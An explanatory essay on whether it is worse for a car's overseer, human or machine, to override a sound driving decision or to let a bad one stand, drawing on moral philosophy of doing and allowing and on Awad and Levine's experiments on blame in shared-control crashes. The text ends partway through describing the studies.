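# Bad and Missed Interventions: Is It Worse to Override a Sound Decision or to Let a Bad One Stand?

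## The two errors a second decision-maker can make

In many dangerous kinds of work, one decision-maker acts while another watches, ready to take over. An airliner has a co-pilot, a self-driving car being tested has a safety driver, and many ordinary cars have a computer that brakes when the driver does not. The primary decision-maker is the person or machine that makes the first decision and normally carries it out. The overseer is the person or machine that watches and can override that decision.

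In a bad intervention, an overseer overrides a sound decision and harm follows. In a missed intervention, the overseer could override a wrong decision but lets it stand, and harm follows. Ethicists have long disputed whether causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, and the two errors seem to be an instance of that dispute. They also matter in practice, because anyone who trains a safety driver or programs an automatic brake has to decide how readily the driver or brake should step in, and making one error rarer usually makes the other more common.

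The terms "bad intervention" and "missed intervention" come from experiments on cars that a human and a machine can both steer, known as cars under shared control. Awad and Levine, with six colleagues, published the experiments in *Nature Human Behaviour* as *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (online in 2019, in print in 2020). Participants read short stories about a fatal crash. An earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), includes the full stories.

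In one pair of stories, Hank rounds a bend on a two-lane mountain road, driving at the speed limit in the right-hand lane. His car's software can override him. In the bad-intervention story, a man is walking in the left-hand lane. Hank stays in his own lane, which is clear, but the software overrides him and changes lanes, and the car kills the man. In the missed-intervention story, the man is walking in Hank's lane and the left-hand lane is empty. Hank brakes, but the brakes fail. He and the software could each still swerve, but neither does, and the car kills the man.

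Hank holds his lane in both stories. That is the right choice in one and the wrong choice in the other because the man's position on the road differs.

### The four cases

Set against the two correct responses, the errors look like this:

| | The overseer overrides | The overseer does not override |
|---|---|---|
| **The primary decision is sound** | Bad intervention: the car leaves a clear lane and kills the man | Correct restraint: the car stays in its lane and nobody is hurt |
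| **The primary decision is wrong** | Correct rescue: the car swerves into the empty lane and nobody is hurt | Missed intervention: the car stays in its lane and kills the man |

Engineers use the same table for alarms. A monitor's false alarm rate is the share of sound decisions that it overrides, and its miss rate is the share of bad decisions that it lets through. These rates also include harmless cases, whereas a bad or missed intervention requires that someone is harmed. For example, a car that brakes hard on an empty road for an obstacle that isn't there has produced a false alarm but not a bad intervention, because no one was harmed.

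Some real events fit the table badly. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian whom neither the car nor its back-up driver had detected in time, and the driver braked too late. Awad and Levine class this crash as a missed intervention, which seems right, since an override that comes too late to help leaves the bad decision standing. A botched rescue is harder to place. If the primary driver is heading for one person and the overseer swerves into another, both have erred, as in every missed intervention. But the overseer did intervene, and the table has no square for a dual-error case with an intervention.

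The table also depends on everyone being able to tell a sound decision from a wrong one. That is easy in Hank's case, where one choice kills a man and the other kills nobody. Awad and Levine wrote another set of stories in which the car must hit either five people or one. They pointed out that a driver who refuses to swerve away from five people into a man who was in no danger has not clearly made an error, and they cited a German ethics commission on automated driving whose report prohibits offsetting victims against one another. People who disagree about the right decision will also disagree about whether the overseer failed, and in which way.

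### Who drives and who watches

Hank's car has a human as primary driver and a machine as overseer. The researchers had Toyota's Guardian in mind, which Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota Research Institute, described in a talk, *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2017 CES* (2017). The driver keeps control except when Guardian anticipates or detects an imminent crash and makes a brief correction. A sister system, Chauffeur, does all the driving. Pratt counted anti-lock brakes, stability control and automatic emergency braking as early forms of Guardian, so cars that pair a human driver with a machine overseer have been on ordinary roads for decades.

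Hank's software either overrides him or leaves him alone. Guardian, as Toyota described it in 2019, blends human and machine input almost seamlessly. It is modeled on fighter jets, in which the pilot moves the stick and a flight-control computer turns the movement into commands thousands of times a second while keeping the aircraft within safe limits. With this kind of blending, it may be impossible to identify the moment when the overseer overrode the driver, so the two-error scheme fits Guardian much less well than it fits Hank's software.

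Tesla's Autopilot reverses the roles, so the software drives and the human watches. In 2016 the owner's manual told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times, although in many situations the system kept steering when they didn't, according to CNN Money's *The most dangerous thing about Autopilot is that it's called Autopilot* (2016). The manual for the present system, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, still requires drivers to be attentive and ready to take over at any moment, and a camera in the cabin now checks their attention. California's motor-vehicle regulator found the name Autopilot misleading in December 2025, and Tesla has stopped using it in its marketing there, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

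Since September 2026 one product has filled both roles. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving will now overtake manual driving to avoid disaster* (2026) describes a new release of Tesla's software that can take over from a person who is driving by hand. It does so when it detects an imminent collision that automatic braking may not prevent, and it can then steer, brake and accelerate. According to early reports in Türkiye Gazetesi's *Tesla artık kazadan kaçmak için kontrolü devralabilecek*, the accelerator stops working during the manoeuvre, and light pressure on the brake slows the car without ending the manoeuvre. The reports also say the software will not swerve if the cameras detect a pedestrian or cyclist in the escape path. That rule could prevent the kind of death in Hank's bad-intervention story, but only if the cameras detect the person.

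MotorBox's *Tesla Automatic Collision Evasion* (2026) raises the question of who would be responsible if the car swerved into the next lane just as a motorcycle arrived there. If the car had not really been about to hit something ahead, the swerve would be purely a bad intervention. Otherwise, it would be a botched rescue.

The experiments also included cars with two human drivers and cars with two programs, and both pairings have some basis outside the experiments. Guidehouse Insights reported that Pratt likened Guardian to a driving instructor, who is a human overseeing another human. Pratt (2019) also proposed using Guardian to check self-driving systems, whether Toyota's or another company's, so that one machine would oversee another.

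People with different job titles can do the same job of oversight. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) mentions the safety monitors who still ride in Tesla's robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area. They serve the same purpose as a co-pilot whose colleague has the controls, although "co-pilot" suggests an equal who shares the flying and "safety monitor" suggests someone who only watches. Awad and Levine define their secondary driver by this job, which is to monitor the primary driver and intervene when the primary driver makes an error. A co-pilot has other work too, but is an overseer while doing this job.

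### What differs between the errors, and what does not

The most obvious difference is that the overseer acts in a bad intervention and does not act in a missed one. Hank's software turns the wheel in one story and leaves it alone in the other. The stories about missed interventions make the omission look more deliberate than it often is, because in each one the overseer decides not to override. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry, killing the car's occupant. According to Tesla, neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white trailer against a bright sky. Choosing not to act and failing to look both count as missed interventions under the definition, but they may deserve quite different verdicts. The stories about bad interventions don't indicate what the overseer saw or why it overrode.

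The danger also has a different origin in each story. In the bad-intervention story, the overseer creates it by overriding the driver and putting the man in the left-hand lane, who had been safe, in the car's path. In the missed-intervention story, the danger exists before the overseer has any decision to make. It arises because the brakes fail, and the error of Hank, the primary driver, is to leave the car on its course. The software then fails to intervene, so the story contains two omissions in a row on top of a mechanical fault. In many real cases, the primary driver does create the danger, as when a self-driving car steers towards someone.

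A bad intervention also has only one wrongdoer, since the primary driver chose correctly, while a missed intervention always has two. Either of those two could have saved the victim, and any blame has to fall on one or both of them.

The last difference is what would have happened without an overseer. Without the software, the man in the bad-intervention story would have lived, because Hank's sound decision would have stood, but the man in the missed-intervention story would still have died. So the overseer made only the first man worse off than he would have been without one. This comparison is easier to apply to Guardian than to Autopilot. Without Guardian, a car still has a driver. But Tesla's manuals require a customer who uses Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to watch the road the whole time, so a trip using either system should not take place without an overseer.

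Not all of these differences hold in every case. The number of wrongdoers follows from the definitions, and so, with the reservation just made, does the victim's fate without an overseer. The origin of the danger can vary from one missed intervention to the next. The overseer always acts in a bad intervention and fails to act in a missed one, but acting does not always mean setting something in motion. After one of its test vehicles was involved in a three-car crash, Toyota re-created the event and found that Guardian's best option was to accelerate away from the other cars. An automatic brake that stopped a driver from doing that could cause a death by holding the car still.

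In both errors, the same number of people die, and the overseer decides last and could have prevented the death by choosing differently. No one is there to correct the overseer's mistakes in either case. Awad and colleagues observe that when a machine oversees a human driver, it is not the human's job to correct the machine's error, whereas in a car that drives itself, correcting the machine is always the human's job.

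In real driving, whether a human overseer could have prevented a crash is a matter of degree. Pratt explained in 2017 that Level 2 systems, the industry's class for driver assistance that a human must supervise throughout, may hand over control with only a second or two of warning. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers roughly 100 feet per second. An overseer with two seconds has only a small chance to intervene, and if there is no chance at all, failing to intervene doesn't count as a missed intervention.

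### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Whether a bad intervention is "worse" than a missed one could mean which is the greater wrong, which deserves more blame, or which an overseer should take more care to avoid, and these questions may have different answers.

Which error is worse is a separate question from how much to blame the person who makes it. The first question is whether there is a stronger moral reason against overriding a sound decision than against letting a bad one stand, when the same person dies either way. Blame depends on what the agent knew, intended and was able to do. Suppose a safety driver swerves because a faulty display shows a child ahead, and kills a cyclist. One can hold that killing the cyclist was worse than failing to save him would have been, and still blame this driver less than one who let the car hit the cyclist while watching a film.

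Awad and Levine draw a similar distinction. They note that calling an action morally wrong, saying that someone has a bad character and judging someone blameworthy are different ways of condemning, and that blame usually goes with a willingness to punish. They asked participants how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death, but not which conduct was more wrong, so their ratings are only indirect evidence on that question. Even the blame ratings are ambiguous for a machine, because people also say that a forest fire is to blame for driving residents from their homes, without meaning to punish it.

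How much care to take over each error is a question about the future, and unlike the other two questions, it depends on how often each error happens and how much harm it does. Suppose a driver makes 100,000 decisions, ten of them wrong, and a monitor overrides one sound decision in every 1,000 and lets through half of the wrong ones. It will override about 100 sound decisions and miss five bad ones. If every miss kills one person and one needless override in fifty does, the misses kill five people and the overrides kill two. If one needless override in ten is fatal, the overrides kill ten. Someone who thinks a death caused by an override is a worse wrong can give it more weight in the total, but that weight alone does not determine how the monitor should behave.

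The desire to avoid blame can even make an overseer or a driver less careful. Awad and Levine worry that people may learn to drive in ways that put the blame on the machine after a crash, for instance by not trying to correct a mistaken override. That would reduce the driver's share of the blame without making the pedestrian any safer.

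## Moral arguments about overriding wrongly and failing to override

Hank's two stories differ in more than the overseer's error, since his brakes fail in only one of them. A closer pair of cases has two safety drivers, Nora and Tom, in self-driving test cars at night, each on a road with two lanes in the same direction. Each car is in the right-hand lane and will stay there unless its driver steers. A man is walking on the road ahead. Both drivers' screens warn of a person ahead in an unknown lane, and either driver could see which lane he is in by looking up, but neither does. Nora guesses that the man is in front of her and steers left, but he is in the left-hand lane and she kills him. Tom guesses that the man is in the left-hand lane and doesn't intervene, but the man is in front of him and the car kills him.

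Nora's error is a bad intervention and Tom's is a missed one. They had the same information and were careless in the same way, and one man died in each case. Suppose also that the cars choose the right lane only half the time in such conditions, so that overriding and leaving the car alone were equally risky. Real primary drivers do much better than that, so overriding without looking is usually riskier than leaving things alone without looking. That would be a good reason to blame Nora more, but for her recklessness rather than for overriding as such. With the risks equal, is what she did still worse in some way?

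### Starting a danger and leaving one alone

The doctrine of doing and allowing holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. The philosopher Philippa Foot gave an early and influential argument for it in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), where she compared two people who must choose between one death and five. The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from a track with five men on it to a track with one. A judge faces rioters who will kill five hostages unless he frames an innocent man and has him executed. Most people think that the driver should steer towards the one man and that the judge must not frame anybody, although the numbers are the same.

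Foot argued that the tram driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge would injure one man to help five others. She called duties not to injure people negative duties and duties to help them positive duties, and held that negative duties are generally stricter.

Her essay also describes allowing a harm by failing to prevent it, which requires that a sequence of events is already under way and that the agent could step in but doesn't. Tom allowed a harm in this way, because the car was already heading for the man. Nora started a new sequence, which killed a man who had been in no danger. Preventing others from injuring people is most of an overseer's job. Foot wrote that the duty to do this is less strict than the duty not to injure people ourselves, though she thought it could still be "a very strict duty indeed".

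Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, used rights to explain why negative duties should be stricter. If other people could kill a man whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, his own wishes would never settle what happened to his body, and the body would seem to belong to the community. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts, Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this shows only a need for some protected rights, and that one could just as well give priority to rights over the upper half of the body.

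Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, tried to fill that gap with the story of Bob, who will die of a snake bite unless he gets to hospital. In one version, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped, and Bob drives on instead of stopping the boulder with his car. In another, the boulder is blocking the road, and Bob pushes it down a slope, where it kills Victor. Most people think Bob may drive on in the first case but may not push the boulder in the second.

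Woollard argues that pushing the boulder intrudes on Victor's body, which belongs to him. She calls this causal imposition. A rule requiring Bob to stop the boulder would put Bob's car and life at Victor's service, which she calls normative imposition. Without some protection against both, nothing would really belong to a person, not even their body. *Doing and allowing harm* (Woollard, 2015) defends the same idea at book length, along with a moderate duty to aid, so she thinks it is sometimes wrong to let others die.

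Nora's act resembles Bob's push, because a chain of events runs from her hands to the man's body. But Tom's inaction is not much like Bob's driving on, because Bob would die if he helped, whereas Tom only had to look up and turn a wheel. Woollard argues that we may allow harm when the alternatives require significant sacrifice, and Tom's alternative required none. Her argument therefore explains what is wrong with Nora's act but does not excuse Tom.

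### What the victim had without the overseer

The man in the left-hand lane would have lived if Nora had not been there, but the man in front of Tom's car would have died even with nobody at the wheel. Frances Kamm, another defender of the doctrine, argues that this difference matters morally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that someone whom an agent lets die loses only life that he would have had with the agent's help. Someone whom an agent kills usually loses life that he would have had without that help, and he has a stronger claim to it. On this view, Nora's victim had a stronger claim to the life he lost than Tom's victim did.

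A cruder version of the argument depends only on whether the victim would have died without the agent, and it gives the wrong answer in some cases. Howard-Snyder imagines an SS officer, Franz, who tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. Franz still plainly killed the prisoner, and he is no less guilty because Hans was available. Similarly, if a faulty back-up system would have steered Nora's car left a moment later, her victim would have died anyway, but her own conduct was just as bad.

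The fact that the man would have died in a world without Tom doesn't clear Tom of responsibility for his death either. Jonathan Bennett, who rejects the doctrine, called it a muddle to think otherwise. The two worlds differ because in the actual one Tom had a chance to prevent the death and didn't use it.

### Harder to justify, but not always worse

Foot's tram driver and judge can each offer a defence, since both have lives to save. Nora and Tom have no comparable defence, because each could have saved the man without loss to anyone. This matters because the doctrine concerns what it takes to justify a harm, and two unjustified harms may be equally bad even if one kind is harder to justify.

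Quinn made this point himself, with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. People have a right that the police not enter their homes without permission, and a stronger right that other citizens not do so. The police can therefore justify entering more easily. Yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse than one by a neighbour. Quinn thought that blame for violating a right depends much more on motive and expected harm than on how hard the right is to override. By that standard, Nora and Tom are equally to blame.

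A defender of the doctrine can reply that Nora needed better evidence than Tom did. Let *p* be the probability that the man is in the car's own lane, so the car's decision is wrong. Suppose a death caused by overriding counts *w* times as much as a death caused by leaving the car alone. Leaving it alone then has an expected harm of *p*, and overriding has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *w*. Overriding is better only when *p* exceeds *w*/(1 + *w*). If *w* is 1, the overseer should override whenever the car is more likely wrong than right. If *w* is 2, *p* has to be above two-thirds, and if *w* is 10, above about 91 percent.

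Nora and Tom both faced a probability of one-half. If *w* is greater than 1, this probability was enough for Tom to leave the car alone but not enough for Nora to steer. Both broke their duty to look up, but Nora also acted on evidence too weak to justify steering. This is a better argument for considering her error the worse one than the bare claim that doing is worse than allowing.

But it seems to conflict with Quinn's and Woollard's own reasons for the doctrine, since they want to protect a person's authority over his own body. The one man on the road bears the risk of both errors. If Nora could ask him, he would presumably want whichever choice gave him the better chance of living, which means setting *w* at 1. It is hard to see how a rule that lowers his chances against his wishes would protect his authority.

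Giving extra weight to wrongful overrides makes more sense when an overseer who swerves would risk the life of someone other than the man ahead, because that person has nothing to gain from the swerve. Foot thought it might matter whether the person about to suffer was uninvolved in the threatened disaster, as a cyclist in a clear lane is. So the case for more caution about overriding is fairly strong on a busy road but weak when there is only a single pedestrian.

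### Overrides that undo a rescue

Nora created the danger by steering, but an overseer can also make a bad intervention by cancelling someone else's rescue. Suppose a driver sees a man in his lane and swerves towards the empty one. The car's software misclassifies the swerve as an error and steers back, and the car kills the man. The software overrode a sound decision, but the man was in danger before it acted.

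Philosophers disagree about whether removing a protection in this way is doing harm or allowing it. Foot counted removing an obstacle that holds back a train of events as a kind of allowing. Quinn and Bennett count it as doing, because the harm comes about through an action. Jeff McMahan thinks it depends partly on who provided the protection. In one of his cases, a firefighter puts a net under a person who has jumped from a burning building, and the person's enemy takes it away. The enemy does harm, whereas someone who withdraws his own unfinished protection only allows it. The software removed the driver's protection, not its own, so on McMahan's view it did harm, though without the enemy's malice.

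For Woollard, such cases depend on who owns the protection. If Bob drives his own car out of the boulder's path, he merely allows the boulder to hit Victor, but if the car is Victor's, Bob does harm by moving it. Her rule covers protections that belong to the agent or the victim, but the swerving car belongs to the driver, who is neither the agent nor the victim.

Anyone who thinks bad interventions are worse because they count as doing harm therefore has to pick one of these accounts before applying the claim to every override. Kamm's argument does not require that choice, because the man would have lived without the software and would have owed his life to the driver's swerve, not to the software's help.

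### Rachels's bathtub cases

Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, argued that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. He was criticizing an American Medical Association policy that let doctors stop treatment in some cases but forbade mercy killing. He reasoned that if the difference between killing and letting die matters in itself, two cases that are alike in every other respect should differ morally.

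In the first case, Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies. While the child is in the bath, Smith drowns him and makes it look like an accident. In the second case, Jones stands to gain in the same way and enters the bathroom with the same plan, but the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones is ready to push the child's head back under, but he doesn't need to, and he watches the child drown.

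Rachels thought that Jones behaved no better than Smith, since both wanted the money and wanted the child dead. If letting die were less bad in itself, Jones's defence that he only stood there would have some weight. Rachels thought it had none, and concluded that the bare difference between killing and letting die makes no moral difference.

Rachels also offered an explanation for why killing seems worse than letting die. Most killings that people hear about are murders, while most cases of letting die that they hear about involve doctors acting from humane motives. People then mistake a difference in motives for a difference between killing and letting die. He added that letting someone die is itself a kind of action, just as a person can insult someone by not shaking his hand, and that a doctor who lets a patient die of a curable illness is plainly to blame.

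Rachels's argument, applied to the safety drivers, takes away Tom's most obvious defence, which is that he did nothing and the car hit the man. The argument also fits Nora and Tom better than Smith and Jones in one respect, because neither driver wanted anyone dead. In the bathtub cases, malice is so prominent that it may hide smaller differences.

Some philosophers deny that Smith and Jones are equal. Kamm thinks that if killing one of the men would bring the child back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Scott Hill objects that the cases don't match, because Jones could choose between killing the child and letting him die, while Smith found the child in no danger and so could not merely let him die. Nora also lacked that option. But Hill supports his objection with a case in which a person finds his cousin already drowning and chooses to kill him instead of letting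 him drown. That choice shows a particular kind of ill will that is absent from a careless guess about lanes.

### Kagan's reply

Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, accepted the bathtub verdict for the sake of argument but disputed drawing a general conclusion from it. Rachels assumes that if a factor ever matters morally, it must make a difference in every pair of cases that vary only in that factor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this rests on what Kagan called the Additive Assumption, that each factor contributes a separate positive or negative amount and the moral status of an act is the sum.

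If moral factors are added together, killing must be worse than letting die by the same amount in every case, so if the difference is zero in the bathtub case, it is zero everywhere else. Kagan asked why the factors should be added and not, say, multiplied. Suppose the extra wrong of killing is multiplied by the strength of the victim's objection to dying. If a patient has freely asked to die, the objection is zero, and killing him is no worse than letting him die. Killing someone who wants to live would still be worse than letting him die, so the difference would matter in many cases and disappear in others.

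Kagan also noted that someone could find a pair of cases with the opposite result. In the case of Bob's boulder, for example, pushing it at Victor seems far worse than driving past. If one pair were enough to prove a general rule, this pair would prove that doing harm is always worse, and the bathtub pair would prove that it isn't. The two inferences can't both be good, so it is safer to reject both.

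This does not mean that Kagan supports the doctrine, and in later work he argued that no account of doing and allowing could both match people's intuitions and turn out to be morally important. His reply also weakens the case against Nora, because the fact that Bob's push is worse than his driving past does not show that she was worse than Tom. It is better to compare Nora and Tom with the case whose surrounding facts are closest to theirs. Bob lets Victor die to save his own life, whereas Jones could have pulled the child out of the water without any real sacrifice, just as Tom could have looked up. Tom lacked Jones's malice, but his failure is still more like Jones's than like Bob's, and this favours treating the two safety drivers alike.

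Bennett reached a similar result with a different argument. He held that an agent does harm if most of the ways he could have behaved would have avoided it, and allows harm if most of them would not have. By this test Nora did harm, since most movements she could have made would have kept her car in its lane, while Tom allowed it, since only a few he could have made would have turned his car out of its lane. Bennett thought that the number of ways was morally unimportant, but that it usually went with how hard the harm was to avoid, which he thought did matter. Either driver could have avoided the harm with one glance, so he would find no moral difference between them.

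Quinn objected to this analysis with a case in which Henry stays still, letting dust settle on an electric circuit and set off a bomb. Any movement would have prevented the explosion. Bennett has to say that Henry does harm by staying still, which seems wrong. A safety driver who sits motionless in a car that would stop at any touch of the controls is in the same position. The objection weakens Bennett's way of distinguishing doing harm from allowing it, but it doesn't affect his point about difficulty. It would be strange to think better of the driver because he could have prevented a death so easily.

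### Accepting the job of catching errors

When a swimmer drowns in front of a lifeguard and a passer-by who can both swim, both have let him die, but most people would hold the lifeguard to a stricter standard because she agreed to watch the water. An overseer has made a similar agreement, which may make letting a bad decision stand as wrong as overriding a sound one, or even worse.

Foot accepted that positive duties vary in strength. Feeding one's own child is a strict duty, while feeding distant strangers may be charity, and she observed that a man can murder his child by starvation as well as by poison. She also remarked that an actor who fails to turn up usually spoils the performance rather than allowing someone else to spoil it. She used the example to distinguish omissions from allowings, but it also fits overseers, because a safety driver's watching is part of how a test car drives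 safely, just as the actor's role is part of the play. Tom's failure to act therefore seems more like the actor's absence than a bystander's inaction.

Suppose a passenger in the back of Tom's car can see the same warning and could just reach the wheel. If she does nothing, she can reasonably say she thought someone else was dealing with it, but Tom can't. If she grabs the wheel and kills the man, people will ask what right she had to interfere, whereas Nora was at least trying to do her job. The role gives an overseer less excuse for doing nothing and more excuse for acting, so it narrows the gap between the two errors.

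Woollard's protection against normative imposition doesn't help Tom either. He agreed to use his hands and attention to serve other people, so demanding that he do so isn't an intrusion. Woollard has also argued that being the only person who can help may oblige someone to make a substantial sacrifice. Roger Crisp and Theron Pummer deny this in a talk abstract from Stockholm University's *Stockholm Philosophy Colloquium*, arguing that her cases don't support it. An overseer's duty doesn't depend on the disputed claim, because he accepted the duty and it seldom requires him to sacrifice much.

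But Tom made his agreement with the company, not with the man on the road, so any complaint the man has must rest on something else. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Who is Wronged?* (1967), a short reply to Foot's essay, suggests a basis for one. Anscombe imagines one person stranded on a rock and several on another. If a rescuer takes his boat to the single person, she thinks, the others have no complaint, because the boat went to someone who needed it. They could complain if he had not used the boat at all. Tom could have helped but helped nobody, so on this reasoning he wronged the man as well as his employer.

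### When others rely on the overseer

People may take less care when they know that someone is watching for their mistakes. Suppose drivers without automatic brakes miss 100 of every 10,000 hazards, and each miss kills someone. With the brakes fitted, they relax and miss 500. The brakes catch 90 percent of those, so 50 people die instead of 100. But 400 of the 500 lapses happened only because the drivers relied on the brakes. If the brakes miss those lapses as often as the others, 40 of the 50 people who died would have lived if the brakes had not been fitted.

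Those 40 would also have lived without the overseer, so the contrast that seemed to count against bad interventions disappears. Kamm's argument applies to them because they lost lives that they would have had without the brake's help. However, the driver chose to relax, and the maker of the brake may have told him not to. The argument is strongest when the overseer, or the people who provide it, invited others to depend on it. Long (1993), in *Abortion, Abandonment, and Positive Rights*, treats a right not to be abandoned as a positive right derived from other rights. An overseer that invites reliance and then stops watching would be a plausible case of abandonment.

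Whether the victim would have lived without the overseer depends on when one imagines the overseer leaving. Suppose Tom's car is a test car that the company would not send out without a safety driver. Without Tom, the car would have stayed in the garage and the man would have lived, but if Tom had been removed one second before the crash, the man would still have died.

Some overseers also want the dangerous action to continue. Quinn describes a passenger who could stop a train before it runs over someone tied to the tracks but lets it go on because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn thinks the passenger kills the victim, since the train acts as his agent. Unlike Tom, who failed to look, a commuter would be in the passenger's position if he saw that his self-driving car was about to hit someone and let it continue because he was late for work.

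The commuter also switched the system on. Jason Hanna discusses someone who poisoned a teapot in the morning and can still warn the victim in the afternoon. Hanna thinks the poisoner must warn the victim even if she could save five other people from drowning instead, but may not drive over an innocent person to deliver the warning. On this view, the duty to prevent one's own earlier act from killing is stronger than the ordinary duty to rescue but weaker than the duty not to kill. The commuter's duty may be weaker than the poisoner's, because switching on the car was not wrong.

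### A duty to leave sound decisions alone

An overseer's job obliges him to leave sound decisions alone as well as to correct errors. The company gave Nora the wheel so that she could correct mistakes, but she made one by overriding a sound decision. Other people also depend on her restraint. A human primary driver who has chosen a clear lane plans his next move assuming the car will stay in it, and a cyclist alongside may do the same.

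Quinn's example of the police shows that a role can both relax a duty and make violating it more serious. Officers may enter a house on evidence that would not excuse a neighbour, but their unjustified break-ins are if anything worse. Similarly, an overseer may override on weaker evidence than a passenger would need, but may still deserve more criticism than the passenger for overriding without checking. Even a strict duty to help does not give anyone a general licence to injure. Foot points out that a parent may not commit murder to get food for starving children.

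So the role can bring *w*, the extra weight on deaths caused by overriding, down towards 1. To make a missed intervention the worse error, it would have to push *w* below 1. If *w* were one-half, an overseer should override whenever the chance that the primary decision is wrong exceeds one-third. If that chance were 40 percent, she would have to steer away from a lane that was probably clear and reduce the man's chance of living from 60 percent to 40, which no sensible account of the job would require.

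The lifeguard example makes a reversal look more plausible than it is because the harms are unequal. A swimmer whom a lifeguard pulls out needlessly is annoyed, but a drowning swimmer she misses dies. Lifeguards should lean towards acting because of this difference in harm, and so should passers-by. When a needless override is as deadly as a miss, the example supports treating the two errors equally. Nora and Tom had the same job and neglected the same part of it, looking at the road.

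A machine overseer has not accepted a job in any ordinary sense, so duties that depend on acceptance must fall on the people who install or sell it. The doctrine of doing and allowing may still apply to the machine's conduct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm argues that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a person can, although reasons that depend on an agent's own point of view may not apply to something without experiences.

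### Whether a second wrongdoer lightens the blame

Nora's car made no mistake, so she is the only one at fault. Tom's car was already in the wrong lane when he failed to correct it. If each death carried a fixed amount of blame, Nora would bear all of it, while Tom would share it with the car or its makers. That would be a reason to judge a bad intervention more harshly than a missed one, even if acting and not acting were morally equal.

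When several people could each have prevented a harm but let it happen, it seems more plausible that each is fully to blame, and that the total blame increases, than that they divide a fixed amount. Suppose that Jones's brother is also in the bathroom, hoping for a share of the money, and both watch the child drown when either could have saved him alone. Few people would say that Jones is now only half as guilty. If a hundred onlookers divided a fixed amount of blame, each would bear one percent, and letting a child drown would become a trivial offence if enough people did it together.

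Compensation, unlike blame, can be divided. A family's loss has a certain size, so if two people owe money for it, a payment by one can reduce what the other still has to pay. People may mistakenly divide blame in the same way. They may also think of causal responsibility in shares, but someone's share in causing a death doesn't settle how badly he behaved.

The case of Franz and Hans partly supports the view that blame is not divided. Hans never touches the prisoner, so the case shows that having someone else ready to do wrong does not reduce Franz's guilt. It does not settle how to assign blame when two people's errors combine. The onlookers in the bathroom are closer to a dual-error case, but both of them do the same thing, whereas in a missed intervention the primary driver errs first and the overseer then fails to correct him.

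That sequence might justify blaming the overseer less than the primary driver. If a human driver steers at someone, this is supported by Foot's view that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to stop others from injuring them. But this compares two people in one car. The question about Tom is whether he would deserve more blame if no one else had erred, for example if a sudden steering fault had put the car on course for the man. He would have had the same warning and the same chance to look up, and his failure would have been just as bad.

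An overseer also can't easily excuse a missed intervention by saying that someone else erred first, because his job is to catch other people's errors. If the first error reduced his blame, it would do so every time he failed to intervene. For example, it would be odd to treat a proofreader leniently for missing a spelling mistake on the grounds that the author made it.

Another person's error can still matter by changing what the overseer had reason to believe. If a human driver had confidently told Tom that the lane was clear, Tom might have been reasonable to trust him and might deserve less blame. Tom's excuse would be that he was given a misleading assurance, and it would be just as good if the driver had made an honest mistake and done nothing wrong.

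### The difference behind each position

The two strongest reasons for treating a bad intervention as worse than a missed one concern where the danger came from and what the victim would have had without the overseer. Whether the overseer physically acts matters less, since an overseer can cause a death by undoing someone else's swerve, and philosophers disagree about whether that counts as doing harm. A missed intervention also involves a second wrongdoer, the person who made the bad decision, but this reduces the overseer's blame only if blame is divided between them, and there is little reason to divide it. The two strongest reasons are weak when the same person would suffer from either mistake, and much stronger when an override endangers someone who was safe in order to protect someone else.

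Those who think the errors are equal rely on the fact that Nora and Tom each had the last chance to save a man, could have done so with a glance, and did not. Rachels's cases support this view by showing that doing nothing is no defence in itself, but after Kagan's reply they can't establish that the two errors are equal in every case.

The argument from the overseer's role rests on the overseer having taken the job, which is true whichever error it makes. Having the job makes a failure to act harder to excuse. Reliance also narrows the difference between the errors, because some victims of a missed intervention, like the victims of a wrongful override, would have lived if there had been no overseer. Together, role and reliance can make the two errors equally bad. A missed intervention is worse only when others depend much more on the overseer's rescues than on its restraint, or when a miss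 does more harm than a needless override.

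## Experiments with cars that have two drivers

Between 2016 and 2019, Awad and Levine asked nearly 5,000 Americans to judge crashes like Hank's. Participants blamed humans and machines about equally for overriding a sound decision. When both drivers erred, participants blamed the machine less than the human, but the size of the difference varied widely between samples.

### The five studies

| Study | Date | Participants | Cars | Stories |
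|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 2017 | 786 | All four pairings of human and machine drivers | Both errors |
| 2 | May 2017 | 779 | Human and machine in either order, human alone, machine alone | Both errors |
| 3 | November 2016 | 973 | Same as Study 2 | Both errors, with someone dying whatever the drivers do |
| 4 | January 2019 | 375 | Human and machine in either order | Missed intervention only |
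| 5 | March 2019 | 2,000 | Same as Study 4 | Missed intervention only |

The first four studies recruited people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and paid them between 30 and 60 cents. For the fifth, the polling company YouGov interviewed 2,189 people and selected 2,000 whose demographics matched those of the US population.

Each participant read about one kind of car, assigned at random. In the first three studies, they read one story about a bad intervention and one about a missed intervention, in random order. In Study 1's car with two humans, John is the main driver and Hank can override him. In the car with two programs, Robo-A drives and Robo-B can override it. Study 2 replaced these two cars with single-driver cars, in which a human or machine either swerves or stays in lane. Studies 4 and 5 presented the crash as a realistic newspaper article.

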